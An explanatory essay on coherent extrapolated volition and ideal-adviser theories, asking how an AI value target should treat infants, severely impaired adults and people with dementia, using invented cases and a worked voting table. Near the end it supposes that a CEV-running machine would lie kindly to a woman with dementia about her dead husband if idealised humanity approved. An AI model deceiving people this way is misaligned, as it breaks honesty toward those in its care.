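# Whose Values to Extrapolate for Infants, People with Severe Cognitive Impairment and People with Dementia

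## The question and the idea of extrapolating what someone wants

A superintelligence is an artificial system that outperforms humans at nearly every intellectual task, including designing better artificial systems. None exists today, but one could shape the whole human future, so its builders would have to decide what it should aim at.

One natural answer is that a superintelligence should do what people want, but nobody can write down what that is. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) draw on moral philosophy, psychology and neuroeconomics to argue that human values are complex and hard to specify. They recommend working from what people would prefer under better conditions of thought. The best-known proposal of this kind is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) sets out in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*.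 A person's extrapolated volition is what they would want if they knew more, reasoned better and were more the person they wish to be. Under CEV, a superintelligence would act on the wishes on which humanity's extrapolated volitions agree.

The definition assumes a person who has wishes about the world, beliefs that may be wrong and some idea of a better self. A baby has hardly any of this. An adult with a severe lifelong cognitive impairment may never have it, and a person with dementia is losing it. Yudkowsky himself raises infants, brain damage and Alzheimer's disease as hard cases. Someone or something must still decide what happens to these people, and a system that acted on wishes it had extrapolated for them might do things that no one, including the people themselves, would endorse.

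### Fred and the diamond

Yudkowsky explains volition through a man called Fred, who faces two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses it is there, but it is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is box B. A friend who knew where the diamond was and handed him box A would not be helping him.

Yudkowsky describes what goes wrong in four ways. Fred opens box A and feels disappointed. He will predictably look back and wish he had chosen box B. He wanted "the box containing the diamond" all along, and chose box A only because he guessed wrong. If he had known one more fact, he would have chosen box B. In Fred's case the four descriptions all favor box B, so it hardly matters which one a helper relies on. But they require different mental capacities. Disappointment requires feeling and some expectation,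 regret also requires memory, and a choice that better information would have changed requires the ability to choose based on beliefs.

In a harder case, Yudkowsky makes Fred a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence, and asks what Fred's volition implies about how to program a benevolent one. Fred would have to learn several disciplines, face moral questions he does not yet know how to ask and perhaps become cleverer. This would take years, and chance events along the way would lead to different Freds who wrote different programs. Today's Fred might not recognise any of them. Yet some of his present wishes bear on the question. He would not want a machine to turn the solar system into paperclips, even though he does not know what a solar system or a paperclip is.

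Yudkowsky calls the procedure that finds a volition a "dynamic". It takes in a detailed model of Fred's brain or mind and the machine's information about the world, and outputs an interpretation of what Fred wants. He doesn't specify the steps in between. A reader's comment under *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests some of them. The machine first builds a model that predicts a person's choices, including bad ones such as drinking from a glass that holds bleach. It then separates the person's values from their beliefs, replaces those beliefs with its own more accurate ones and runs the model again. This time the model predicts that the person would choose water. The commenter only assumes that values and beliefs can be separated, and expects any accurate model of human choice to be very messy.

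A procedure can be called an extrapolation and still reveal nothing about the person. Yudkowsky jokingly imagines one that replaces Fred with a potted plant and decodes the waving of its leaves. If a procedure must add language, memory and the ability to reason to a mind before that mind can form a considered wish, someone has to explain why the wish still belongs to the original person.

### What the extrapolation changes

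Yudkowsky's formula contains four upgrades. "Knew more" applies to the diamond case, where we correct Fred's false belief and see what he chooses. "Thought faster" applies to a person who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but who after another week's thought would see and prefer a way that needs three ropes and a teddy bear. Yudkowsky also uses the phrase for thinking better, including with a mind that has more neurons.

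The upgrade "were more the people we wished we were" changes a person's character. Suppose Fred has decided to kill Steve and explains that Steve hurts people and someone must stop him. In fact Fred hates Steve, and his explanation is a rationalisation. Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes to be free of it one day. If the extrapolation reduces his hatred, as he would wish, Fred gives up the plan and is horrified that he ever had it. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition, although it is his decision.

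The phrase "had grown up farther together" adds other people to the extrapolation. Yudkowsky does not want the views that a person would reach alone in a padded cell, and he expects social life to contribute to niceness. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, doubts that it does, pointing out that groups fall into groupthink and favour their own members, while individuals working largely alone produced much of the most distinguished moral philosophy.

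The dynamic also has to determine whether Fred wants a given desire to count before it determines what Fred wants. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an entry in an online reference work on AI and mathematics, later restated the individual version with three directions of improvement: more knowledge, more arguments considered, and more self-knowledge together with some self-control. The entry acknowledges that self-control raises a puzzle, because someone must say which parts of the self should control the others.

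These upgrades depend to very different degrees on what is already in the person's mind. A helper can supply a missing fact, but the wish to be a better person has to come from the person. Others are entitled to set Fred's hatred aside on his behalf because he himself hopes to outgrow it. If someone has no such hope, a helper who removes one of that person's desires does so on the helper's own authority.

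### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky offers three rough measures of how an extrapolation can go astray. He calls them ad hoc and expected to replace them.

Spread is how widely an extrapolation varies across different possible results. If someone has a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, and the outcome depends on things nobody can predict or compute, then their volition has spread. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when a person would not want the banana if they got it but would complain indignantly if they didn't.

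Distance is how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person as they are now, and it also reflects how firm the steps leading to that wish were. At short distance, the person would agree with the wish as soon as someone explained it. At medium distance, they would need long education and argument before the wish looked obvious in retrospect. Yudkowsky puts Fred's change of heart about Steve at this distance. At long distance, the person as they are now would not understand the wish at all.

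When spread and muddle grow too large, Yudkowsky wants a young system to leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut down in a controlled way, rather than guess. He is stricter about people extrapolating for one another. He thinks a friend should not extrapolate past the point where Fred would readily agree, because people predict each other badly and are too fond of interfering in other people's lives for their own good. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the friend should accept his decision. Yudkowsky acknowledges that society makes exceptions, which he calls dangerous, and gives parents and children as his example. An infant cannot hear the argument and disagree, so this safeguard against meddling does not protect her.

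### The ideal adviser

Philosophers developed a version of this idea for individuals long before anyone proposed building it into a machine. Rosati (1995) traces it from Henry Sidgwick through John Rawls and Richard Brandt to Peter Railton, and calls these theories "Ideal Advisor" accounts. Railton set out his version in two 1986 papers, "Facts and Values" and "Moral Realism". In his definition, quoted by Loeb (1995), a person's good is "what he would want himself to want, or to pursue" if he could view his present situation with full and vivid information and no errors of reasoning.

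Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, constructs the adviser from an actual person, A. The adviser, A+, is A with unlimited powers of thought and imagination, complete knowledge of his own constitution, history and circumstances, and flawless reasoning about means and ends. A+ considers what he would want A to want if he were in A's actual condition. Something is good for A if and only if it would satisfy an interest of A's that A+ would identify in this way.

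In Railton's example, Lonnie is a traveller abroad who feels miserable and craves a tall glass of milk. He is dehydrated but cannot tell this by introspection, and milk would upset his stomach and make the dehydration worse. Lonnie-Plus knows this. He also knows how distasteful Lonnie would find clear liquids and how much better they would soon make him feel, and he would want Lonnie to want them. Like Fred, who wants box A because he wants the diamond, Lonnie wants milk because he wants to feel better, and both are mistaken about what would get them what they want.

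Railton asks what A+ would want for A, not what A+ would want for himself. A+ already has all the information there is and wants no more, while A would benefit from more. Railton admits that A+ may be unable to ignore his own situation completely, and he compares the problem to an instrument that disturbs what it measures. The disturbance presumably grows as A and A+ become more different. Lonnie and Lonnie-Plus differ mainly in what they know, but an adult who has never used language would differ from his perfectly informed adviser in almost every way.

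On Railton's account, clear liquids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body, his tastes and his surroundings. The adviser wants them because of those facts, but wanting them does not make them good for him. This is encouraging for people who cannot choose, since a dehydrated baby needs water whether or not she can form a wish about it. But the adviser still has to pick out which facts matter and how much, and Railton builds the adviser from the person's own psychology. A newborn has little psychology to build from, which is a familiar difficulty for theories that base a person's good on desires.

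Railton's argument that A+ would have definite views depends on two conditions, each of which he calls a big "if". The first is that a large change of belief can be reached through many small ones, whose order makes no difference in the end. The second is that the description of A+ fixes the whole content of his beliefs, and so largely fixes his desires, which tend to vary with beliefs. Both conditions limit what Yudkowsky calls spread. They look reasonable for a thirsty tourist, but much less so for a mind that has yet to acquire most of its beliefs.

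The Arbital entry counts Railton's theory among the closest antecedents of extrapolated volition, but the two differ in a way that matters for people who cannot speak for themselves. Railton's adviser gives advice for A's life as it is. Yudkowsky's formula is based on what an improved person would wish, and it is less clear whether that wish concerns the improved person's life or the original one's. For example, a man who cannot speak might love warm baths and the company of one familiar carer. A greatly improved version of him might want neither for himself, but might well recommend both if asked what he would want if he were back in the original man's place.

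### Having a say and having someone decide

People who ask whose values should count often confuse the question of whether a person's volition helps decide everyone's future with the question of whose volition decides what happens to that person. Someone can have a say in one but not the other. A five-year-old has no vote, but her dislike of fish may determine what she has for supper. A man with dementia may stay on the electoral roll even though his daughter decides where he lives.

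Baum treats CEV as a form of social choice, which means deriving a group's decision from the views of its members. He divides the design of any such system into three problems: standing, or whose views count; measurement, or how to find out what each member values; and aggregation, or how to combine the results. Baum argues that designers must answer all three at the outset rather than leave them to the machine, because any process that later reconsiders the answers will use the designers' original ones to do so. He points to the United States, where women first gained the vote when men voted to let them have it.

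Moret notes in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* that CEV's extrapolation base, the set of beings whose volitions the system extrapolates and counts, consists of presently existing humans. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* likewise refers to what "currently existing humans" would want. Moret is concerned with animals and digital minds, but his argument for why membership matters is general. He imagines a CEV that extrapolates only men, or only the chief executive of the company that builds the machine. Everyone else would then matter only as far as the included people, on ideal reflection, cared about them, and nobody could be sure that they would care enough.

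Read literally, the proposal includes infants and impaired adults because they exist and are human. But it doesn't specify what to extrapolate for them or who decides how they live. Baum's remarks on children show how easily these questions are confused. Democracies exclude children from voting because they lack intellectual and moral capacity. About a quarter of the world's people are under 15, and leaving them out is arguably unfair and could bias the outcome, since young people disagree with their elders on some matters. But Baum thinks the exclusion may have no great effect as long as parents have standing, because parents invest heavily in their children's success. This offers some reassurance about how a common decision would treat children in general, but less about how it would treat an impaired man of thirty whose parents have died. It also leaves open what a parent should choose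 for a particular child.

The hardest part of including these people is measuring their values. Even for competent adults, measurement does not give a single answer. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how people weigh future gains and losses against present ones, in which the discount rates ran from minus 6 per cent to infinity, and he attributes much of the variation to the method of measuring. He also does not accept that reflection always improves a view, and gives the example of the philosopher David Benatar, whose careful reasoning led him to conclude that it is wrong to have children. For future generations and non-sentient nature, which cannot answer questions, Baum describes measurement by proxy, in which someone who is available tries to state the views of someone who is not. This is an obvious option for babies too, but it again raises the problem of whom to appoint and how to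 find out what the appointee really thinks.

Aggregation matters mainly for the common decision. Yudkowsky would consider how strong and clear preferences are as well as how many people hold them, so a strong, clear preference in 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a minor, muddled one in 60 per cent. Baum replies that this requires a way to compare the strength of different people's preferences. For Yudkowsky, strength can come from stronger emotions or a more settled philosophy. An infant has plenty of emotion but no philosophy, so it is hard to say how much weight her preferences should get.

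### Ana, Ben and Clara

Three invented people illustrate the difficulty. Ana is six months old and healthy. She knows her parents, reaches for things she likes and cries when she is hungry or frightened, but she has no words and no idea that she will grow up. Ben is thirty and has a lifelong cognitive impairment so severe that he has never been able to make or state a considered choice. He enjoys music and warm water, and strangers distress him. Clara is eighty and has advanced dementia. She ran a school, brought up two children and had firm opinions about how she wanted to live and die. She now remembers almost none of this, but she is usually cheerful when someone takes her into the garden.

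Ana will probably become a competent adult, Clara used to be one, and Ben neither was nor will be, so each raises a different problem. Others might try to anticipate the wishes of the adult Ana will probably become, but that adult's character will depend partly on how they treat Ana now, so their decision helps shape the person who will later judge it. Clara has left decades of evidence in what she said, signed and did. The dispute over her is less about what she used to want than about whether it still binds anyone now that she seems content with something else. Ben never forms a considered wish at any point in his life, so whoever extrapolates for him must either stay close to his present likes and dislikes or make up an adult who never existed. A theory based on Ana's future therefore can't be applied to Ben, and Ana has too little past for the approach used for Clara.

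Yudkowsky's measures also give odd results here. Nobody can explain a vaccination to Ana, so a wish for one is at a long distance from her, although the adult she becomes would probably agree to it at once. For Clara, the distance depends on whether the explanation goes to the headmistress she used to be or the woman in the garden she is now. Ana's spread is wide for the familiar reason that a baby may grow into many different adults. Ben's is wide because he would become a different man depending on how he was given language and reasoning, and nothing in his life so far favours one way of doing it over another.

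## Letting humanity's combined volition decide

To settle Ana's, Ben's or Clara's future, Yudkowsky would have a superintelligence work out what humanity as a whole would want done about people in their condition, rather than what each of them would want alone. He gives this answer while explaining why the superintelligence should not simply grant every individual their own extrapolated wish.

An individual dynamic grants each person's extrapolated wishes separately, while a collective dynamic produces one decision from everyone's extrapolated wishes. Either could serve as the initial dynamic, the procedure that programmers install first and that may later rewrite or replace itself. Yudkowsky offers coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) only as an initial dynamic, a way of asking people what arrangement they want. He thinks they will probably want something quite different from CEV.

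### What separate extrapolation could do to an infant

An individual dynamic would extrapolate only from a person's mind as it is. Yudkowsky suspects that for infants, people with brain damage and people with Alzheimer's disease, the result might lack the moral and social complexity to want what most other people would call rescue. Most people would say that curing Clara's dementia would rescue her. But Clara hardly knows that she has lost anything, and a machine that improved on her present wishes might give her a better garden without detecting any wish to have her old mind back.

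Infants raise a further problem. Yudkowsky points out that the idea that a baby is destined to become a human, by which he evidently means someone with an ordinary adult mind, comes from her genes and her parents, not from her psychology at six months. Under an individual dynamic, nothing outside the infant counts unless her own extrapolated volition gives it weight, so the wishes of Ana's parents would not count. A machine that took individualism too literally could "wrench infants off their course to becoming humans" and turn them into what Yudkowsky calls super-infants, presumably minds with enormous powers and an infant's concerns.

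He compares this to following philosophy off a cliff, but he offers no evidence about infant psychology, and the danger depends on which upgrades the machine applies. CEV's formula includes growing up farther together with other people. An extrapolation that took Ana through a childhood among people who loved her would probably end with someone who was glad to have grown up. The danger arises with what Yudkowsky calls "pure" individual volition, which leaves out that childhood. But including it requires deciding beforehand that Ana should have a childhood.

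### A hatch that opens one way

Yudkowsky accepts that individual volition might make sense as a final arrangement, but he objects to starting with it. Under an individual dynamic, people's separate extrapolations could not redesign the rules that divide people from one another and govern how they interact. The programmers would have to get those rules right the first time, and any mistake would be permanent. Under a collective dynamic, humanity's combined volition could still decide to give each person control of their own life. Yudkowsky calls this a one-way hatch, because people can move from a collective dynamic to an individual one but not back.

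For an individual dynamic, the programmers would also have to decide at the outset what counts as an individual. Yudkowsky would instead start with the humans alive today and let their combined volition decide whether to extend citizenship to chimpanzees in the next round.

His preference depends on which dynamic people could leave for the other. In an exchange with a reader, he says he would favour an individual dynamic if people could leave it for a collective one but not the reverse. He also admits that if libertarianism is the correct moral view, he is wrong to design a procedure that allows coercion, and that his argument about leaving does not change this. He had once ruled out even the smallest effect on anyone without their consent, but later came to think that such effects are a deep part of human life. Infancy is the clearest example, since babies are taught to speak without their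 consent.

The argument works better for rules than for particular people. If humanity concluded that infants should go their own way, Yudkowsky expects the combined volition to correct his mistake with no harm done. But this avoids harm only if humanity decides before anyone acts. Once a machine has brought Ana up to adulthood, nobody can give her the life that might have developed from her mind at six months, and if the machine lets her go her own way instead, nobody can give her the childhood she missed.

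### What humanity might choose

Yudkowsky calls the treatment of infants a fundamental moral question without an obvious answer, and he leaves several outcomes open. A thirty-second-century civilisation might let super-infants go their own way, since by then it might contain far stranger minds and see no reason to judge their choice. People who care intensely about individual rights might want to give every infant a private universe, whatever the majority thinks, and future humanity might come to agree with them.

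Alternatively, humanity might define a range of satisfactory starting states for a mind and require any mind outside the range to grow into it. A six-year-old would have to become an eighteen-year-old before deciding how to develop further. Yudkowsky treats it as a separate question whether an older and wiser mind could choose to become six again. For Ana, the rule would resemble ordinary upbringing. For Clara, it would mean restoring abilities she used to have. Ben would have to acquire a kind of mind he has never had, and he might lose much of what he now enjoys on the way. A majority could easily pass the rule with children in mind and apply it to Ben without much thought.

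Humanity's combined volition might also reach a conclusion that looks monstrous to people today. Yudkowsky therefore considers appointing a Last Judge, someone chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness who looks at the predicted outcome and answers only yes or no. The programmers may switch the machine off before it starts but may not steer it, because that would amount to taking over the world. To show how hard the Last Judge's job is, he imagines the judge seeing weeping parents who have lost their infants to the new arrangement, and then the wise philosophical justifications for it. He doesn't expect this outcome, but he says that if he wrote down ten such questions, he would not get them all right.

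A judge's horror is poor evidence that a future is bad. Yudkowsky asks how Americans of 1800 would have reacted to the America of 2000. Some would have been glad that slavery had ended, but even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. A Last Judge from 1800 might have rejected the whole future because it accepted interracial marriage, even though that acceptance was an improvement.

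The single yes or no also protects small groups badly. Suppose the predicted future is excellent for nearly everyone and terrible for people like Ben. The judge cannot remove only the part that harms them, and must accept or refuse the whole future. Yudkowsky would allow the programmers about three attempts, so a refusal need not be final, but the judge would still be under great pressure to accept an injustice to a few people for the sake of everyone else.

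### Why infants count and other mammals wait

Arbital's entry on CEV gives Yudkowsky's later reasons for including infants and other powerless people, such as isolated tribes that have never heard of artificial intelligence and people frozen after death whom future medicine might revive. His first reason is that much of the appeal of CEV is to avoid being a jerk, and ignoring powerless living people seems more jerkish than ignoring the powerless dead. He adds that these people will be present in the future that the machine shapes, and that their relatives might take offence if the programmers left them out. Finally, he argues that including everyone alive keeps the boundary simple and makes it a Schelling point, an answer that people can settle on without negotiating because it stands out.

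He would not include other mammals, again for several reasons. We might be mistaken about how much mammals matter, and giving them votes at the start would lock that mistake in. If we are right to care about them, our extrapolated volitions will reflect that. Extrapolated animals might also have very strange preferences that we would regret including. And other mammals are not sponsoring the project, allowing it to go ahead or getting angry at being left out.

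The first two reasons also apply to Ana. We might be wrong about what her extrapolation would contain, adults could protect her without giving her a vote, and a volition extrapolated from a six-month-old mind might be very strange. Yudkowsky notices that these reasons could justify excluding everyone except the people who build the machine, and he relies on the reason about sponsorship and anger to avoid this. Ana can't sponsor anything or object to it either, but her parents can, and she will live in the resulting world. Ben will live in it too, but if his parents are dead, there may be nobody to take offence for him. His place then depends on common decency and the convenience of a simple boundary.

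A commenter under the Arbital entry lists rival rules for whose volition should count and how much, including equal weight for every living person, equal weight for every creature that anyone can plausibly extrapolate, weight according to present influence, and equal weight for every human who has ever lived. The commenter thinks none of them stands out enough to settle the question. The second rule might well include some animals and exclude Ben. Moret would include all sentient beings, which removes the need to explain why a human infant counts and a chimpanzee does not.

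In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks how CEV should deal with "marginal persons", human beings whose standing as persons is in doubt. Including "everyone alive" does not settle the question, because people disagree about when a human being begins and ceases to count. Programmers who included a newborn but excluded a fetus the day before birth would have to justify the distinction, which would draw them into the dispute over abortion.

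### When the majority overrules the weak

A collective dynamic lets most people decide what happens to the rest. Yudkowsky considers a case in which 80 per cent of humanity agree and the other 20 per cent hold a different view. He accepts that there is a real possibility the larger group would vote to disenfranchise the smaller one, or to make its members grow into people like themselves. For infants and impaired adults, the second danger is also what he hopes for in Ana's case. The power that keeps her on course to adulthood could also force other people to change in ways they would hate.

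A reader named Christian Rovner tells Yudkowsky that this makes him very uncomfortable, and wants people to have protection at least over their own lives. Yudkowsky replies that a machine can learn about inalienable rights only from people who believe in them. Programmers who wrote in a list of rights would be imposing their morality on everyone else, and he thinks he would get at least three wrong if he drew up ten. He guesses that humanity's combined volition would put a bill of rights into whatever replaced the initial dynamic. Until then, the only guarantee is the Last Judge or whatever other check the theory turns out to require.

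Arbital's entry also replies that, because strong wishes carry extra weight under CEV, a small group that cares intensely about animals could protect them from a majority that gains little by hurting them. This protection would be much stronger for infants, because nearly everyone has been close to a child and hardly anyone would gain by harming one in a world of plenty.

But a rule that lets strong feelings prevail can also help people who strongly want to do harm. Bostrom has proposed settling moral disagreements through a kind of parliament, in which delegates use their limited influence on what matters most to them. In the original version, if the talks fail, one delegate chosen at random becomes dictator. Suppose one person in a hundred would create hell for everyone else, and hell is a hundred times as bad as heaven is good. A one per cent chance of hell is then as bad as heaven is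 good, so the spiteful delegates can demand almost anything in return for dropping the threat. Thomas Cederborg pointed this out, and in a 2023 note Yudkowsky agreed that it rules out using a random dictator as the baseline for negotiation.

Yudkowsky also suggests a safeguard against a selfish majority. The people who contributed to the project would extrapolate their own combined volition and use it only to approve or reject everyone's. If they rejected it, the machine would try again, leaving out anyone whose extrapolated decision process would, given unchecked power, ignore other people's volitions and welfare. This may be fair to selfish adults, but it could also exclude Ana if her extrapolation stayed close to her present mind, because a baby does not yet have much concern for other people's welfare.

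### Extrapolating infants in order to count them

If infants belong to the extrapolation base, the machine has to extrapolate their volitions. Yudkowsky describes the machine modelling each mind in detail and estimating what that person would think after learning more, reflecting for a year or growing up for fifty years. So the collective dynamic seems to require the same step that made the individual dynamic dangerous. The machine must still work out what Ana would want, although it will add her answer to billions of others rather than act on it alone.

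He also explains why a machine cannot look for the wisest possible version of someone without first consulting that person's own judgement of wisdom. An extrapolation, he says, must climb the mountain of a person's volition from the foothills of their current self, and the volition cannot reach down like a "skyhook" to lift it. The difficulty is that Ana has no such judgement to consult and Ben has never formed one.

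Yudkowsky can reply that the machine is trying to estimate the volition of a population. Details of one person's volition may only add to the spread of the estimate, or may never agree with other people's closely enough to matter. He imagines a machine that estimates with 99 per cent confidence that between 78 and 82 per cent of people would agree to some proposition, without certainty about any particular person's answer. Such an estimate could stay accurate despite many mistakes about infants. Ana's upbringing also no longer depends on her own extrapolation, since adults who want children to grow up can outvote it.

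This reduces the harm only if the errors are random. Random errors about a thousand infants will largely cancel out, but if the procedure turned every infant into the same sort of super-infant, their wishes would agree closely and the machine would wrongly count that agreement as coherence. Children are also too numerous to ignore, and programmers would need to explain how the method changes between a baby and a boy of fourteen, who is far easier to extrapolate. A collective dynamic can determine how a machine should treat Ana before anyone knows how to count her properly, so it answers the question of who decides for her better than the question of what her own vote should be.

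### How much a distant wish should weigh

Even a correctly extrapolated infant might have little influence, because Yudkowsky proposes that CEV should be cautious about approving actions and sensitive to objections. As distance, muddle and spread increase, a wish to make something happen should lose force faster than a wish to prevent something. In his example, people's far-future selves have an 80 per cent chance of prizing cheesecake for reasons nobody today can grasp. That might not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake now, but it probably justifies stopping people from destroying existing cheesecakes.

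Almost everything an extrapolated Ana could want for the world is far from her present mind. Under these rules, her wish for a good school system would therefore count for very little, while a banker's wish for lower taxes might count nearly in full. The youngest people would have the least positive influence on the results, even though they will live with them longest.

Ana's objections would keep more of their force. She already dislikes pain, hunger and being left alone, so it would take little extrapolation to conclude that she would object to a future full of them. The same is largely true of Ben, who makes it very clear that strangers distress him. People who mainly need protection may benefit more from a strong power to reject outcomes than from a weak power to bring them about.

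Yudkowsky also demotes these rules a few pages after setting them out. He says he had confused an initial dynamic with a pleasant world to live in, and that the rules belong to the pleasant world. If every change needed a compromise, humanity might never be able to replace the programmers' first attempt. He instead wants to let a sufficiently strong agreement rewrite the initial dynamic altogether, and would keep the rules at that stage only if they didn't interfere. A critic therefore can't treat the low weight of Ana's wishes as a settled part of CEV.

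Without the rules, however, nothing determines how much Ana's distant wishes should count. Giving them full weight would make an uncertain guess about a six-month-old count as much as a competent adult's clear and settled wish. Yudkowsky still gives distance some role, since he later suggests extrapolating far enough for people's medium-distance wishes to agree without interfering with long-distance vetoes. That would preserve Ana's power to object, but he never says how strong it should be.

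### A vote among a hundred people

An invented example shows how much depends on these choices. A hundred people must decide, by a bare majority, whether everyone should give up a little to provide familiar human carers for anyone who cannot speak for themselves. Seven of them are like Ana, Ben or Clara. The other 93 are competent adults. On reflection, 45 of these adults are in favour and 48 are against. CEV is not a simple majority vote, but treating it as one makes the arithmetic easy to follow.

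If the group leaves the seven out, the proposal fails 45 to 48. If a machine extrapolates each of them individually, the result depends on how likely each extrapolated person is to support the proposal and on any discount for distance. A trustee, a person who speaks or decides for someone who cannot, might instead cast each of the seven votes.

| How the seven votes count | For | Against | Result |
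|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody casts them | 45 | 48 | Fails |
| Extrapolated singly, 90 per cent chance of support, full weight | 51.3 | 48.7 | Passes |
| Extrapolated singly, 90 per cent chance of support, half weight | 48.15 | 48.35 | Fails |
| Extrapolated singly, 60 per cent chance of support, full weight | 49.2 | 50.8 | Fails |
| Trustees all judge that the carers would benefit the person they represent | 52 | 48 | Passes |
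| Trustees vote their own opinions, in the same proportions as the other adults | 48.4 | 51.6 | Fails |

In the second row, seven votes with a 90 per cent chance of support add 6.3 to one side and 0.7 to the other. Halving their weight would reverse the result, and so would lowering the chance of support from 90 to 60 per cent. For Ben, nobody has a good way to tell which of those percentages is closer to the truth. Trustees avoid this guesswork, but only if they vote on behalf of the person they represent. If they vote their own opinions, seven adults just get a second vote.

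The wording of the proposal can matter too. Suppose the seven already have carers and the motion is to remove the carers. Suppose also that distance weakens a yes more than a no, as in Yudkowsky's first rules, so that a distant yes keeps half its weight and a distant no keeps four fifths. With the same 90 per cent chance that each of the seven would want the carers, removal gets 48.35 votes and opposition gets 50.04. The seven can therefore keep their carers, although they couldn't have obtained them by a vote.

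How Ana, Ben and Clara are counted matters only because the adults are closely divided. If the adults were split by more than seven votes, no method of counting would change the result. Strength of feeling could matter far more. Suppose ten of the 45 supporters have an infant or an impaired relative, and their wishes count three times as much because they feel more strongly. Support then rises to 65 against 48, even with the seven left out. In a real population, people who cannot speak would probably be helped more by the votes of those who care about them than by their own, and someone whom nobody cares about would be worst off.

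### Recent judgements of CEV

Yudkowsky's Arbital entry describes CEV as far too difficult for a first attempt at advanced AI. It suggests CEV as a possible target for a second system, after a more limited one has removed the immediate danger. In his 2023 note, Yudkowsky adds that CEV probably wasn't a good thing for unenhanced humans to try to implement, even with a long time to deliberate.

Other researchers doubt that there is a single volition to find. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) calls CEV perhaps the most perfect statement of the idea that humanity has a hidden goal for AI to discover, and rejects it as not very useful. *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025) develops an approach to AI safety that does not rely on what it calls the axiom of rational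 convergence, roughly the assumption that rational discussion would eventually lead people to agree. Its central image comes from the philosopher Richard Rorty, who compared moral progress to sewing a large, varied quilt rather than to seeing one deep truth more clearly.

This criticism is partly unfair to Yudkowsky. The 2024 paper retells his story of religious extremists who program a superintelligence, but in its version the extremists and an atheist discover that they share a single volition. In Yudkowsky's version they can agree on a procedure, but the extremists still hope it will favour their faith. He also accepts that humanity may want nothing coherent, in which case CEV should fail safely. Where people disagree only about some things, Arbital's entry would have the machine leave those things alone, just as it would let people choose their own pizza toppings. But a baby cannot wait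 for humanity to agree about how to bring her up. If the machine leaves the matter alone, Ana's parents decide for her, and whoever happens to be looking after Ben continues to decide for him.

In *Positive Alignment* (2026), Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, who include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, treat CEV as a historical precursor of their own programme. They want AI systems to actively support human flourishing as well as avoid harm, and they don't assume that extrapolating flourishing leads to one coherent endpoint. They would let people and communities choose their own goals, and they warn against systems that impose a view of the good life. This is a sensible safeguard for someone who can choose, but Ana and Ben can't authorise a system to guide them. The paper also describes theories on which a good life consists of pleasure, or of things, such as close relationships,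 that are good whether or not anyone wants them. These theories are more helpful for Ben, who enjoys music even if he can't endorse a plan that includes it.

In *Position*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) object that CEV is "volitional all the way down", meaning that what humanity would want remains the only test of what is right. They would instead hold AI systems to fixed minimum standards of competence, factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, which no wish could override, however well extrapolated. Any extrapolation already needs competence and accuracy to work, but requiring honesty would change how the machine behaves, because a machine running CEV would deceive people if it found that an idealised humanity approved of kind deceptions. Someone caring for Clara might face this choice every morning if Clara asked where her dead husband was. Under CEV, the machine could tell her that he was at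 work if idealised humanity approved, while Kazeev and Phan would allow it to choose its words gently or say less, but never to lie to her.

Their floor gives less guidance about what the machine should try to achieve. Kazeev and Phan measure competence by results, and the user's goal determines which results count. Ben has never set such a goal, so even a perfectly honest and competent machine would need someone else to say what treating him well means.

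## Extrapolating each mind from its present state

Moret would answer that Ben already has goals. Moret holds that all sentient beings, those that can have pleasant or unpleasant experiences, have goals simply because they are sentient. At the very least, they want the pleasant experiences and want to be free of the unpleasant ones. Ben likes music and dreads strangers, and a machine could extrapolate these preferences as it would anyone else's.

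His proposal, Sentientist Coherent Extrapolated Volition, gives a superintelligence the goal of doing what all present and future sentient beings would agree that they want if they had much longer to think in better conditions. He designed it to include animals and digital minds, but it also makes a strong case for extrapolating infants and impaired adults from the minds they have now, because it doesn't depend on what kind of mind a being ought to have or will have later. The superintelligence would start from Clara as she is now, in the garden, and that starting point already favors one side of the dispute over her.

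### Relying on other people's goodwill

Moret's comparison with a CEV that extrapolates only men is an argument about risk, since the men might come to care enough about women, but nobody could count on it. The same argument applies to a CEV that extrapolates only competent adults and leaves out Ana and Ben. It is weaker in this case, because most adults already care about babies, and Moret expects any group of humans to show more concern for other humans than humanity shows for animals. But he also cites research in which people give more consideration to those who are close and similar to them. Ben resembles hardly anyone who would be making the decision, though Ana is close to many people.

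Moret's reply to Yudkowsky also bears on the suggestion that adults could protect infants without counting the infants' own volitions. If including everyone in the extrapolation base made no difference to what the machine did, nobody would lose anything by it. If it does make a difference, the excluded beings get less consideration than they would if they were included. Moret adds that people building such a machine in an earlier period would probably have excluded many powerless humans without feeling they were doing wrong. The fact that an exclusion feels acceptable today is therefore weak evidence in its favour.

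Yudkowsky argued that we might be wrong about how much mammals matter, and that this is a reason not to include them at the start. Moret takes the same uncertainty as a reason to include every being with a non-negligible chance of being sentient. If a being may be able to suffer, our actions may harm it, and some chance of harm is worse than none. Moret's test would answer Bostrom's question about marginal persons without referring to birth. A newborn passes it, and so, presumably, does a fetus late in pregnancy.

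The test also admits many other beings. One reader objected online that the world's 20 quadrillion ants would then make humanity's wishes negligible. The reply was that the machine should multiply the strength of each interest by the probability that the being is sentient. Hardly anyone doubts that Ana and Ben can feel, so their interests would keep nearly full strength under this rule, whereas Yudkowsky's discount for distance would have shrunk most of Ana's positive wishes. The rule would give less protection against the ants if biologists became certain that ants feel. The result would then depend on how strong an ant's interests are, which nobody knows how to measure.

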